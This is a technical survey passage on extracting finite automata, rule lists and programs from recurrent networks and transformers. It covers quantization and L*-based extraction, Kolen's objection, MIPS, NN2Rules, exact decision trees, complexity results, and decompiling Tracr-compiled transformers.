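With q = 2, the upper region runs from 1/2 to 1, so it contains both accepting and rejecting vectors. The first vector reached in that region is 1/2, which rejects, so the automaton rejects everything. Each step from 4 to 16 to 64 regions cuts the disagreement to a quarter and adds two states. But dividing the range into thirds describes the network perfectly with three states, low, middle and high. A 1 moves up one state and a 0 moves down one, except that a 1 in the high state or a 0 in the low state changes nothing. The finer partitions need more states and are still wrong, because none of their boundaries falls on 2/3.

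### Automata that outperform their networks

Omlin and Giles tested the method on a language defined by a random ten-state automaton. They trained 25 networks with eight state units on each of five training sets, then extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. They discarded any that misclassified a training string and, among the rest, preferred the one with the smallest q, which always had the fewest states. The table gives average error rates on the language for two of the training sets.

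| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | Up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |

The smallest automaton was the best classifier, but it described the network less well. With 1,000 training strings, the network misclassified 4.59% of long strings and the automaton 0.02%, so they disagreed on at least 4.57% of long strings, compared with at least 0.83% of short ones. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors on long strings to internal states that become less stable as the string goes on. The automaton does not reproduce this drift because its states are exact by construction.

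Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, builds on a 2005 review with the same main title. Jacobsson found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most studies had used networks that performed well, for which the two measures are nearly the same. Jacobsson compares an extraction method that aims for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes how the patient would be if healthy.

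Most methods in the survey follow the same steps but carry them out differently. Some replace the equal intervals with clustering algorithms, which fit the regions to the vectors that the network visits. Others replace the search with a recording of the network as it processes a data set. In such a recording, the same region and symbol can lead to two different next regions. One group kept only the more frequent transition, while others kept both and assigned them probabilities. Only one algorithm in the survey ignored the network's internal state.

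Jacobsson's assessment was fairly negative. He found almost no comparisons between methods and little progress towards more complex networks, and no later algorithm had replaced the first. He remarks that if the techniques had really succeeded, researchers would have tried them first whenever a new architecture appeared. Part of the problem was the amount of computation required. According to *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, methods had to limit either the number of clusters or the search through the state space, and either limit may reduce fidelity.

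Jacobsson thought a good partition should group vectors that behave alike, whether or not they lie close together. His algorithm, CrySSMEx, refines its regions on this principle and is designed for fidelity to the network. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, applies a variant to a network trained to predict language.

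### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that extraction methods can return automata the network does not implement. He started from automata theory, where two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two vectors in the same region need not meet that condition, however small the region.

Kolen's example is a network with three state units, fixed weights and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The network output A from every point at first and B after one step, but at the seventh step it output A for some and B for others. After 50 steps, the points had spread over the full range of states the network visits. A smaller ball would only have delayed this. The network is deterministic, but an observer who sees only which region the state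 is in would conclude that the network sometimes chooses its next state at random. A method that keeps only the first vector in each region would miss this apparent randomness and return an incorrect deterministic automaton.

In Kolen's other example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each rotation produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because checking a sequence requires comparing two counts of unlimited size. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a language in a still more complex class. Kolen concluded that the apparent complexity depends on the observer.

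The wheel example is weaker than it looks, because the unlimited counts appear only when the observer pools wheels of different speeds. A wheel with one fixed speed produces at most three different sequences per rotation, and a finite automaton can list them. Jacobsson also reports the objection that Kolen divides continuous time into steps as well as space into regions.

Kolen also accepted that the objection doesn't matter if the goal is to obtain a good automaton and throw the network away. It applies when the automaton is supposed to explain the network.

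### Networks with stable states

Kolen's three-unit network is harder to dismiss, but not every network behaves like it. Jacobsson cites a 1996 proof by Casey that extraction works in principle if the network robustly implements a finite automaton. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) showed how to build such a network by assigning one unit to each state of a known automaton and setting the relevant weights to H or −H. If H is large enough, each unit stays close to 0 or 1 after every step, so small disturbances cannot build up. They proved that the network then matches the automaton on strings of any length. A network built from a 100-state automaton made no errors on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each once H exceeded 6.3.

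These are compiled networks, so their stability is weak evidence about networks that learn by gradient descent. Van Rossem and Saxe used gradient descent to train a network with 100 hidden units on all parity strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string. As the training error reached zero, its states began to merge. Once a finite number remained, the network gave correct answers at every length.

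In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same outputs for every possible future input. That meets Kolen's criterion for being the same state, so at least some trained networks contain an automaton. According to van Rossem and Saxe's theory, though, states merge only if there is enough training data and the initial weights are small enough. Without these conditions, a network could fit its training strings perfectly and never develop a finite set of states.

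Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can also learn to process languages that are not regular, which no finite automaton can describe exactly. Jacobsson describes a test that Blair and Pollack had proposed for such cases, which is to make the partition finer and see whether the number of states keeps growing. This test can mislead. In the toy network, the number of states keeps growing as q goes from 4 to 16 to 64 and beyond, although three are enough.

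### Learning an automaton from queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who introduced RASP four years later, extracted automata without choosing a partition in advance. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network, and returns a counterexample if it does not.

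For a network that computes parity, L* starts with the empty string, which the network rejects. The network accepts "1", so this string must lead to a different state. Further queries show that "0" and "11" behave like the empty string and that "10" behaves like "1". Every transition now leads to a known state, and L* proposes the two-state automaton.

Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second automaton, built from a partition of the network's state space that starts as a single region. They explore both automata in parallel and look for two kinds of conflict:

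- The network classifies a string differently from the L* automaton. The string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different L* states. Some continuation must then separate those states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results. Either the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the region contains vectors that behave differently and the method splits it.

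The partition therefore becomes finer only where the network's behavior requires it. Every counterexample is a real disagreement, and concrete network outputs support every state in the final automaton. A poor partition therefore cannot add unsupported states, which removes one of Kolen's worries. But the method can still miss distinctions, because the two automata may match each other and both be wrong about the network.

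Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random languages defined by ten-state automata over a three-letter alphabet. In the main experiments, eight of the nine extracted automata had ten or eleven states, and average fidelity was at least 99.8% even on strings of 1,000 symbols. In a larger set of 54 experiments, extraction recovered the exact target language 36 times. In one case, extraction stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

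Weiss and colleagues also ran quantization on their networks, with q = 2. It could not finish within 1,000 seconds, by which time it had often produced over 60,000 states. These unfinished automata covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, although their fidelity was often above 99% on the strings they did cover. They suspect that even this figure overstates how well the method works. With at least 2⁵⁰ possible regions, each vector that the search visited may have had its own region, so the automaton would mostly have recorded individual vectors instead of grouping them into shared states.

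### Counterexamples in apparently perfect networks

The search for counterexamples also exposed errors in the networks themselves. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, so a finite automaton can track them only to a limited depth of nesting. Each new counterexample extended the automaton by about one level, up to a depth of eight. The resulting automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of training strings. With counterexamples from random sampling, the automata reached depths of only two and three. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted and that random sampling missed.

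Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the extraction failed. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next revision was not finished before the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. They found such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

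Random sampling does have one advantage, which is that it can provide a statistical guarantee. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses it to learn automata that read trees instead of strings. For the i-th equivalence query, the method draws

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples. The probability that it ever accepts an automaton with a disagreement rate above ε is then at most δ. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, the first query needs only 369 samples. But the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplies the samples. It allows disagreement on 1% of them, and on any number of inputs that the distribution rarely produces, such as email addresses without an @ sign.

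Some recent methods build a large automaton from example strings and then merge states that appear to be equivalent, which avoids the need for equivalence queries. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata this way for all seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small regular languages. Using more data during extraction improved the results. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) applies merging to a more general type of automaton.

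### MIPS: from recurrent states to Python

An automaton with thousands of states may have a short description if its states follow a pattern. For example, an automaton extracted from a network that adds up its inputs needs a separate state for every possible total, but a program can store the total in one integer variable. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that looks for such patterns and writes the result as Python code.

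1. **Train a small network.** MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that reaches 100% test accuracy on the task.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. MIPS transforms the network into a simpler equivalent, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. **Find discrete states.** MIPS checks whether the state vectors form a regular grid, which it can number with integers, or a set of clusters that it can label with bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5.
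4. **Find formulas.** The network is now a lookup table over integers or bits. MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a loop.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the state vectors form four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The core of the resulting program is:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, a is the output digit and b is the carry. The operator ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the addition method taught in school.

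Simplifying a network's weights can make the extracted program much easier to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program with constants such as 198, 483 and −187 and no obvious purpose. With this step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Both programs came from a network trained on the same task, so much of the first program's apparent complexity came from the arbitrary form of the weights.

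MIPS produced programs with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to write programs from examples, did so for 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. A selection of the tasks shows the limits of MIPS.

| Type of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of recent numbers | Last 2 to last 7 | None |
| Parity | Last 2 bits, last 3 bits, all bits | Last 4 bits |
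| Addition of two numbers | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Most frequent digit so far | None | Digits 0–1, 0–2 and 0–3 |

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, the states lay close to a grid, but noise or non-linearity put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person could still see the formula, but MIPS needed every entry to fit. Other networks did not use discrete states. The networks that tracked the most frequent digit stored information in continuous quantities, the situation Kolen had warned about. MIPS returned no formula for these networks instead of a wrong one, because it requires a formula that works perfectly.

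MIPS's success rate of about half also overstates how well it would work on networks in general. Michaud and colleagues removed every task for which training did not produce a perfectly accurate network, and they used the smallest network that worked for each remaining task. MIPS as tested therefore does not meet Craven's standard that a method should need no special training or architecture. Michaud and colleagues also formally verified that the binary-addition program works for numbers of any length, but this does not prove that the network would match the program beyond the lengths they tested.

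### Transformers and longer inputs

A transformer has no state that it passes from one symbol to the next, so extracting an automaton requires choosing something to serve as the state. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used the vector from which the transformer computes its output, and applied the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to extract Moore machines, which are automata with an output for each state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also uses L*, but describes its state transitions as more of a "simulation" than a true picture of how transformers process a language. An extracted automaton may therefore predict a transformer's outputs without describing how the transformer computes them.

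Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For six simple languages, extraction returned the exact target automaton in 17 of 18 runs. On one of these languages, the transformers were right at only 95.0% of the last ten positions, but extraction still returned the target automaton every time, so the automaton disagreed with the transformers at the other 5%. As with Omlin and Giles's networks, the extracted automaton was more accurate than the model it came from.

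On parity, the transformers worked only on strings shorter than those in training. At the last ten positions of the test strings, their accuracy was 45.8%, and the extracted automata matched their outputs 49.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet in two of the three runs, extraction finished in less than a quarter of a second. The automata evidently matched the transformers on the strings the search examined, but not on long ones.

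Decompiled programs will probably fail in the same way. A program can apply its rule at any length, while the transformer may stop following that rule somewhere beyond its training length. High fidelity on short inputs would not rule this out. A fair test would include longer inputs and search for disagreements rather than rely on random samples, which missed the errors in the email network.

Decompilers may also create structure by forcing continuous values into discrete categories. Replacing softmax weights with yes-or-no selections, or an MLP with a table of cases, divides a continuous space into regions, much as quantization does. This should work well where the transformer's values form tight clusters, as in MIPS's binary-addition network. Where the values are more spread out, a strict method will find no program, and a more lenient one will need more and more cases. Some of those cases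 may reflect only where the decompiler drew its boundaries, like the extra states of the toy network.

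## Why exact translations grow so large

Most rule-extraction methods give up some fidelity, although for some kinds of network a computer can write out rules that match the network on every input. These exact rule sets are often far too large to read, and their size depends on the rule language as well as the network.

Suppose a threshold unit has ten Boolean inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −4.5. It turns on when at least five inputs are on. Ordinary rules join their conditions with "and", so every group of five inputs needs its own rule. A rule that left out one of its five inputs would wrongly apply when only the other four were on. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs from ten, so the shortest exact list has 252 rules. The table compares this list with other exact descriptions of the unit, and does the same for a unit that needs at least 10 of its 20 inputs on.

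| Exact description | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in a table of all inputs | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Leaves of a decision tree that tests one input at a time | 462 | 352,716 |
| Ordinary rules | 252 | 184,756 |
| States of an automaton that reads the inputs in order | 6 | 11 |
| m-of-n rules | 1 | 1 |

El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that ordinary rules can replace an m-of-n rule, so it saves space but adds no expressive power. Alexander and Mozer used m-of-n expressions as the basic language of their rules for single units. RASP is equally compact here. Both units turn on when at least half their inputs are on, so one short program can compute both by averaging the inputs over all positions and comparing the result with 1/2.

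No language has this advantage on every function. Parity on ten inputs needs 512 ordinary rules with ten conditions each, and no single m-of-n rule computes it, but an automaton needs only two states. In any given language, most functions have no short description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten Boolean inputs and fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ binary descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than its 1,024-bit table. The choice of a language for extraction therefore depends on a guess about which functions networks learn.

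### NN2Rules: exact rules for categories

Many modern networks use the ReLU function, which outputs a unit's total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit can take many values, so the older assumption that units are either on or off does not hold. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) introduces a method that tracks these values exactly for categorical inputs.

In their example, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each category is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. After some simplification, the two hidden units compute

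n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

and the tomato counts as ripe if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is above zero. The extraction then runs as follows.

1. **Split each hidden unit into cases.** For a red tomato, neither total can be negative, so both units output medium + big. For a yellow one, neither total can be positive, so both output 0.
2. **Combine the cases.** The output total is 2·(medium + big) − 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for yellow ones.
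3. **Split again.** For red tomatoes, the total is 1 if the size is medium or big and −1 if it is small.
4. **Write the rules.** A tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

A language with the condition "not small" would need only one rule. In a deeper network, every layer can split the existing cases further. NN2Rules also processes the features in a fixed order. This makes cases quick to combine, but Lal and Mithal acknowledge that it breaks some rules into several narrower ones.

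Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public data sets with six to nine features, using networks with only nine hidden units in two layers. The rules list the cases in which the network outputs yes, and every other input counts as a no. They also made a shorter list for each network by dropping the rules that matched no training example.

| Task | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Their fidelity where the network is wrong |
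|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptability of a car | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact rule list for the income network is seven times as long as a list of all the distinct positive examples in its training data. Dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity on test data by less than one percentage point. For the nursery network, dropping just 38 of 280 rules lowered fidelity slightly on average, but much more on the inputs the network misclassified. Those inputs made up 1.2% of the test data and more than a third of the disagreements between the network and the shortened list.

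Lal and Mithal conclude that their rule lists can be "safely pruned". That seems right for the income network, but not for the nursery and car networks if the aim is to find where those networks make mistakes. A pruned list can also differ from the network in only one way, by outputting "no" where the network outputs "yes".

### Exact decision trees for continuous inputs

Rules that test one continuous input at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) avoids the approximation by allowing conditions on weighted sums of inputs. Its algorithm, EC-DT, turns any feedforward ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree.

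1. **Test the first layer.** The tree checks for each hidden unit in turn whether its total is positive.
2. **Rewrite the next layer.** Once the tree has established which units are on, the layer is linear. Units that are off contribute nothing, while the others pass on their totals. The totals in the next layer are therefore weighted sums of the original inputs, and the tree can test them in the same way.
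3. **Collect the leaves.** Each leaf corresponds to one pattern of on and off units, with a linear formula for the output.
4. **Remove contradictions.** The algorithm discards any pattern whose conditions no input can meet.

For example, a network can detect whether exactly one of two Boolean inputs is on by adding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Two hidden units could have four on-off patterns, but here they can't both be on at once, so three leaves remain.

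In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, most networks had ten hidden units and thus 1,024 possible patterns. Depending on the task, an average of about 10 to 282 rules remained, each with roughly 9 to 11 conditions. One task was to recognize human skin from the red, green and blue values of a color. A typical rule from an ordinary decision tree classifies a color as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The exact tree's rule for skin has 11 conditions, such as −0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23.

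The exact trees for this task had fewer rules on average than the ordinary trees, 29 compared with 48, even though the ordinary trees had a fidelity of only 91.9%. But 29 rules with 11 conditions each contain over 1,200 weights and thresholds if written out separately, while the network has 56 weights and biases. Thrun's remark that networks are their own best description is true here, at least if the shortest description is the best.

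Nguyen and colleagues also tested a less exact method, Extended C-Net. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the outputs of the last hidden layer, then translates the tree's tests into conditions on the inputs.

| Task | Exact rules | Extended C-Net rules | Extended C-Net fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting forged banknotes | 45.7 | 3.9 | 99.8% |
| Recognizing skin | 28.9 | 7.7 | 92.6% |
| Identifying particle collisions | 109.9 | 43.1 | 86.8% |

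On the banknote task, approximate descriptions were more than ten times shorter than exact ones, with almost no loss of fidelity. On the particle-collision task, they lost over 13 points of fidelity and still needed 43 rules. The fidelity lost by shortening a description therefore varies greatly between tasks, even for networks of similar size.

EC-DT also quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. On the particle-collision data, building the tree took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30. Every ten additional units multiplied the time by about 1,000, as expected if each unit doubles the number of patterns. At that rate, 40 units would take 67 years. Some of this time is spent on patterns that turn out to be impossible, so the final list of rules need not grow as fast as the time.

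Explaining a single decision takes much less computation than translating the whole network. Running the network on one input shows which units are on, and this immediately gives the rule that covers the input. This took Nguyen and colleagues 0.0035 seconds on average, and the rule had perfect fidelity within the region it describes.

### The difficulty of finding and checking descriptions

Complexity theory explains part of this gap between one input and all inputs. It classifies problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is considered tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a yes can be verified in polynomial time given the right evidence, and co-NP is the class where a no can be. The hardest problems in each class are called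 complete. They have no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in NP has one (P = NP), which most researchers doubt. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP.

*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) shows that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, as is learning them directly from data, so training a network first does not remove the difficulty. Finding the shortest list of ordinary rules would still be hard with a complete record of the network's behavior. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table* (Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues) gives a simpler proof of the known result that this problem is NP-complete even when the input is a table of all the function's values.

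*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking a proposed rule is also hard. The proof starts from a logical formula and builds a ReLU network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when no inputs satisfy the formula. A fast method for checking all such rules would therefore also solve satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, quickly. This helps explain why Thrun's validity intervals, which are fairly quick to compute, fail to prove some correct rules.

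Wurm proved a similar result for Boolean networks, whose units have hard thresholds and whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. That proof puts the difficult formula into the rule's condition and works with any network, so it reveals little about networks. The ReLU result is more informative, because its rule is simple and all the difficulty lies in the network.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to explain individual decisions of different classifiers. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that settles the output whatever the other inputs are. If seven inputs of the 5-of-10 unit are on, any five of them are a sufficient reason. This explanation has five conditions, while a complete description of the unit needs 252 rules. For a single threshold unit, the smallest sufficient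 reason is easy to find by adding the most influential inputs first. With just one hidden layer, finding it is NP-hard, according to *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

Adolfi and colleagues mainly studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output without the other neurons. They proved their results for multilayer perceptrons in general, without assuming that the weights came from training.

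| Problem | What the result covers | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do k ordinary rules describe a function exactly? | Any Boolean function, given as a full table | NP-complete | Allender and colleagues |
| Does a given rule hold for all inputs? | Feedforward ReLU networks with rational weights | co-NP-complete | Wurm |
| Do some k input values settle the output? | Multilayer perceptrons, even with one hidden layer | NP-hard | Adolfi and colleagues |
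| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for one given input? | Multilayer perceptrons | NP-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| Is there one for all inputs? | Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |

Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Even someone who had the right circuit would still need to verify it on every input, which is itself a hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard for several kinds of approximate answer, and that it is still intractable when the network is shallow.

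Adolfi and colleagues did find one useful problem that is tractable, which is to find a circuit that works on a given input, together with one neuron whose removal would break it. Removing neurons one at a time until the output changes is enough to find such a pair, but the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that an automated pruning method published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 is well suited to this easier problem, but unlikely to find minimal circuits in general.

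Pruning can stop too early when two units cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a total and the other subtracts 5, removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so a method that tests one unit at a time keeps both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that there are infinitely many configurations in which greedy pruning can end with a circuit that still contains a smaller working circuit.

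### Worst cases and trained networks

Assuming P does not equal NP, these results rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, but they do not show that trained networks are hard cases. Wurm's network encodes a logic puzzle in its weights, and gradient descent may rarely produce anything like it. Programs that solve NP-complete logic problems also do well on many practical examples, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for questions about single inputs.

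Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite circuits that turned out to be unfaithful or larger than necessary, and methods whose performance varied widely between tasks. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. MIPS extracted short Python programs from some small trained networks, so at least some of these networks are manageable.

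The difficulty of finding a translation is also separate from its length. The 252 rules for the 5-of-10 unit are easy to find, and a faster computer would not reduce their number. Conversely, a network could have a very short description that no practical method finds. The evidence on length is more direct than the evidence on difficulty, because NN2Rules and EC-DT produced their long lists from trained networks.

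### One formula for each dimension

Theorists have translated transformers into several kinds of formal logic, mainly to establish which tasks transformers can perform. According to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), these translations usually contain one formula for each dimension of the residual stream. A wider transformer therefore gets a longer description than a narrower one, even if both compute the same thing.

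Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with 256 dimensions to find the most frequent token in a sequence, and another with 16 dimensions to do the same with only two symbols. Their method produced programs with the same structure for both. A translation that wrote one formula per dimension would instead start with 256 formulas for the first and 16 for the second.

The individual formulas also tend to lack a clear meaning. Suppose a transformer stores two yes-or-no facts, a and b, as numbers. It could keep a in one dimension and b in another, or a + b in one and a − b in the other. Later layers can undo the mixing, so both versions can produce the same outputs. But a formula for a + b or a − b doesn't describe either fact separately.

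Translating a transformer dimension by dimension thus resembles the decompositional approach, but without the named units that Towell and Shavlik could rely on. Better variables can remove the dependence on width. D-RASP does this by describing information in terms of tokens and positions, but its exact programs still grow exponentially with the number of layers. The program for one four-layer transformer has over 16 million lines.

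### Exact programs for transformers

Like Craven's networks, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length always has an exact description, even if it is only an enormous table. Many transformers should also have more structured exact programs, but these will almost always be too long to read. Whether decompilation succeeds will therefore depend on how well it simplifies these programs and which primitives, or built-in operations, it uses.

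Simplification will probably leave unnecessary parts in the program, because fast pruning methods can't guarantee a minimal result. So a long program would not prove that the transformer has no short one. As with the nursery network, the simplified program may also be least faithful on inputs the transformer gets wrong.

One m-of-n rule can replace 184,756 ordinary rules, and the right primitive can shorten a program just as dramatically. But researchers can shorten almost any program by adding a suitable primitive after they have seen what the transformer does. Short programs will be much stronger evidence of simple computation if researchers fix the primitives in advance and then apply them to new tasks.

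## Reading back networks that were written as programs

A decompiler is easiest to check on a network whose program is already known. Since 2023, researchers have been able to make such transformers with the Tracr compiler, and some have used its output to train decompilers. In November 2026, several groups showed that language models can write the weights of small networks without training them, which provided a second source of program-like networks.

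### How Tracr turns a program into weights

An example from *Tracr* computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x".

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation and links to the operations that use its result.
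2. It lists the values that each node can produce. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite, so these lists are finite too.
3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each piece comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

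The fifth step does the most to make the result readable. A categorical variable gets one dimension per category, exactly one of which is 1 at any time, and a numerical variable gets a single dimension. The example network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`. No other variable uses those last two dimensions, so a mixture like the a + b and a − b in the previous section cannot arise.

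Attention follows from the same encoding. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a vector from each with a weight matrix between them. If each vector has a single 1 and otherwise 0s, this multiplication simply looks up one entry of the matrix. The compiler can therefore copy a true-false table into the weights, with a large number c for "true". For `prevs` and three positions, the relevant part of the matrix is:

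| | Draws on position 0 | Draws on position 1 | Draws on position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At position 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| At position 1 | c | c | 0 |
| At position 2 | c | c | c |

The softmax function turns these scores into nearly equal weights on the selected positions. If c is 10 and there are two positions, only one of them selected, the other gets less than 0.005% of the attention. A second matrix makes the head read `is_x` from the selected positions and write the average into the dimension for `frac`. Softmax weights have to add up to one even where a program selects nothing, so every input begins with a marker that can receive the attention in that case.

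An MLP with categorical inputs and outputs works as a lookup table. With two inputs of ten values each, the table has up to 100 entries. For numerical inputs, the MLP approximates the required function with straight-line segments.

Tracr can compile programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' original RASP paper, although some need rewriting first. For example, Tracr does not accept two selections joined by "or", which the counting program in the first section used. The compiled transformers have no layer norm. Tracr's developers regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not a full validation.

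### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

A compiler can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed, so a neural network can learn from these examples to translate weights back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) built such a decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*.

Thurnherr and Riesen's generator starts with a pool of two variables, `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks one of five RASP operations at random, applies it to available variables and adds the result to the pool. After a while it starts removing variables once it has used them, until a single output remains. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or that took minutes to compile. That left about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, which compiled to transformers with 8 to 42 weight matrices.

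The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from OpenAI's Whisper speech-to-text models to take in weight matrices instead of sound. Each matrix becomes one input token, a long list of numbers with a label for the matrix's type and position. The decompiler outputs RASP code with four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each token given the correct tokens before it. In the second, it continued from its own output, as it would in practice.

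| Share of test programs | Correct beginning supplied | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's figure of over 30% exact matches comes from the easier test, so 26% is the fairer number. Functional equivalence is a more useful measure than exact matching because many different programs can compute the same function. In one case the decompiler wrote "x if x is positive, otherwise 0" where the original took the absolute value of x. The variable could never be negative, so both lines did the same thing. The unaided decompiler probably did better on functional equivalence because it could build on its own earlier choices. With the correct beginning supplied, it might choose a different but valid order of operations and then have to continue from lines that didn't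 fit that order.

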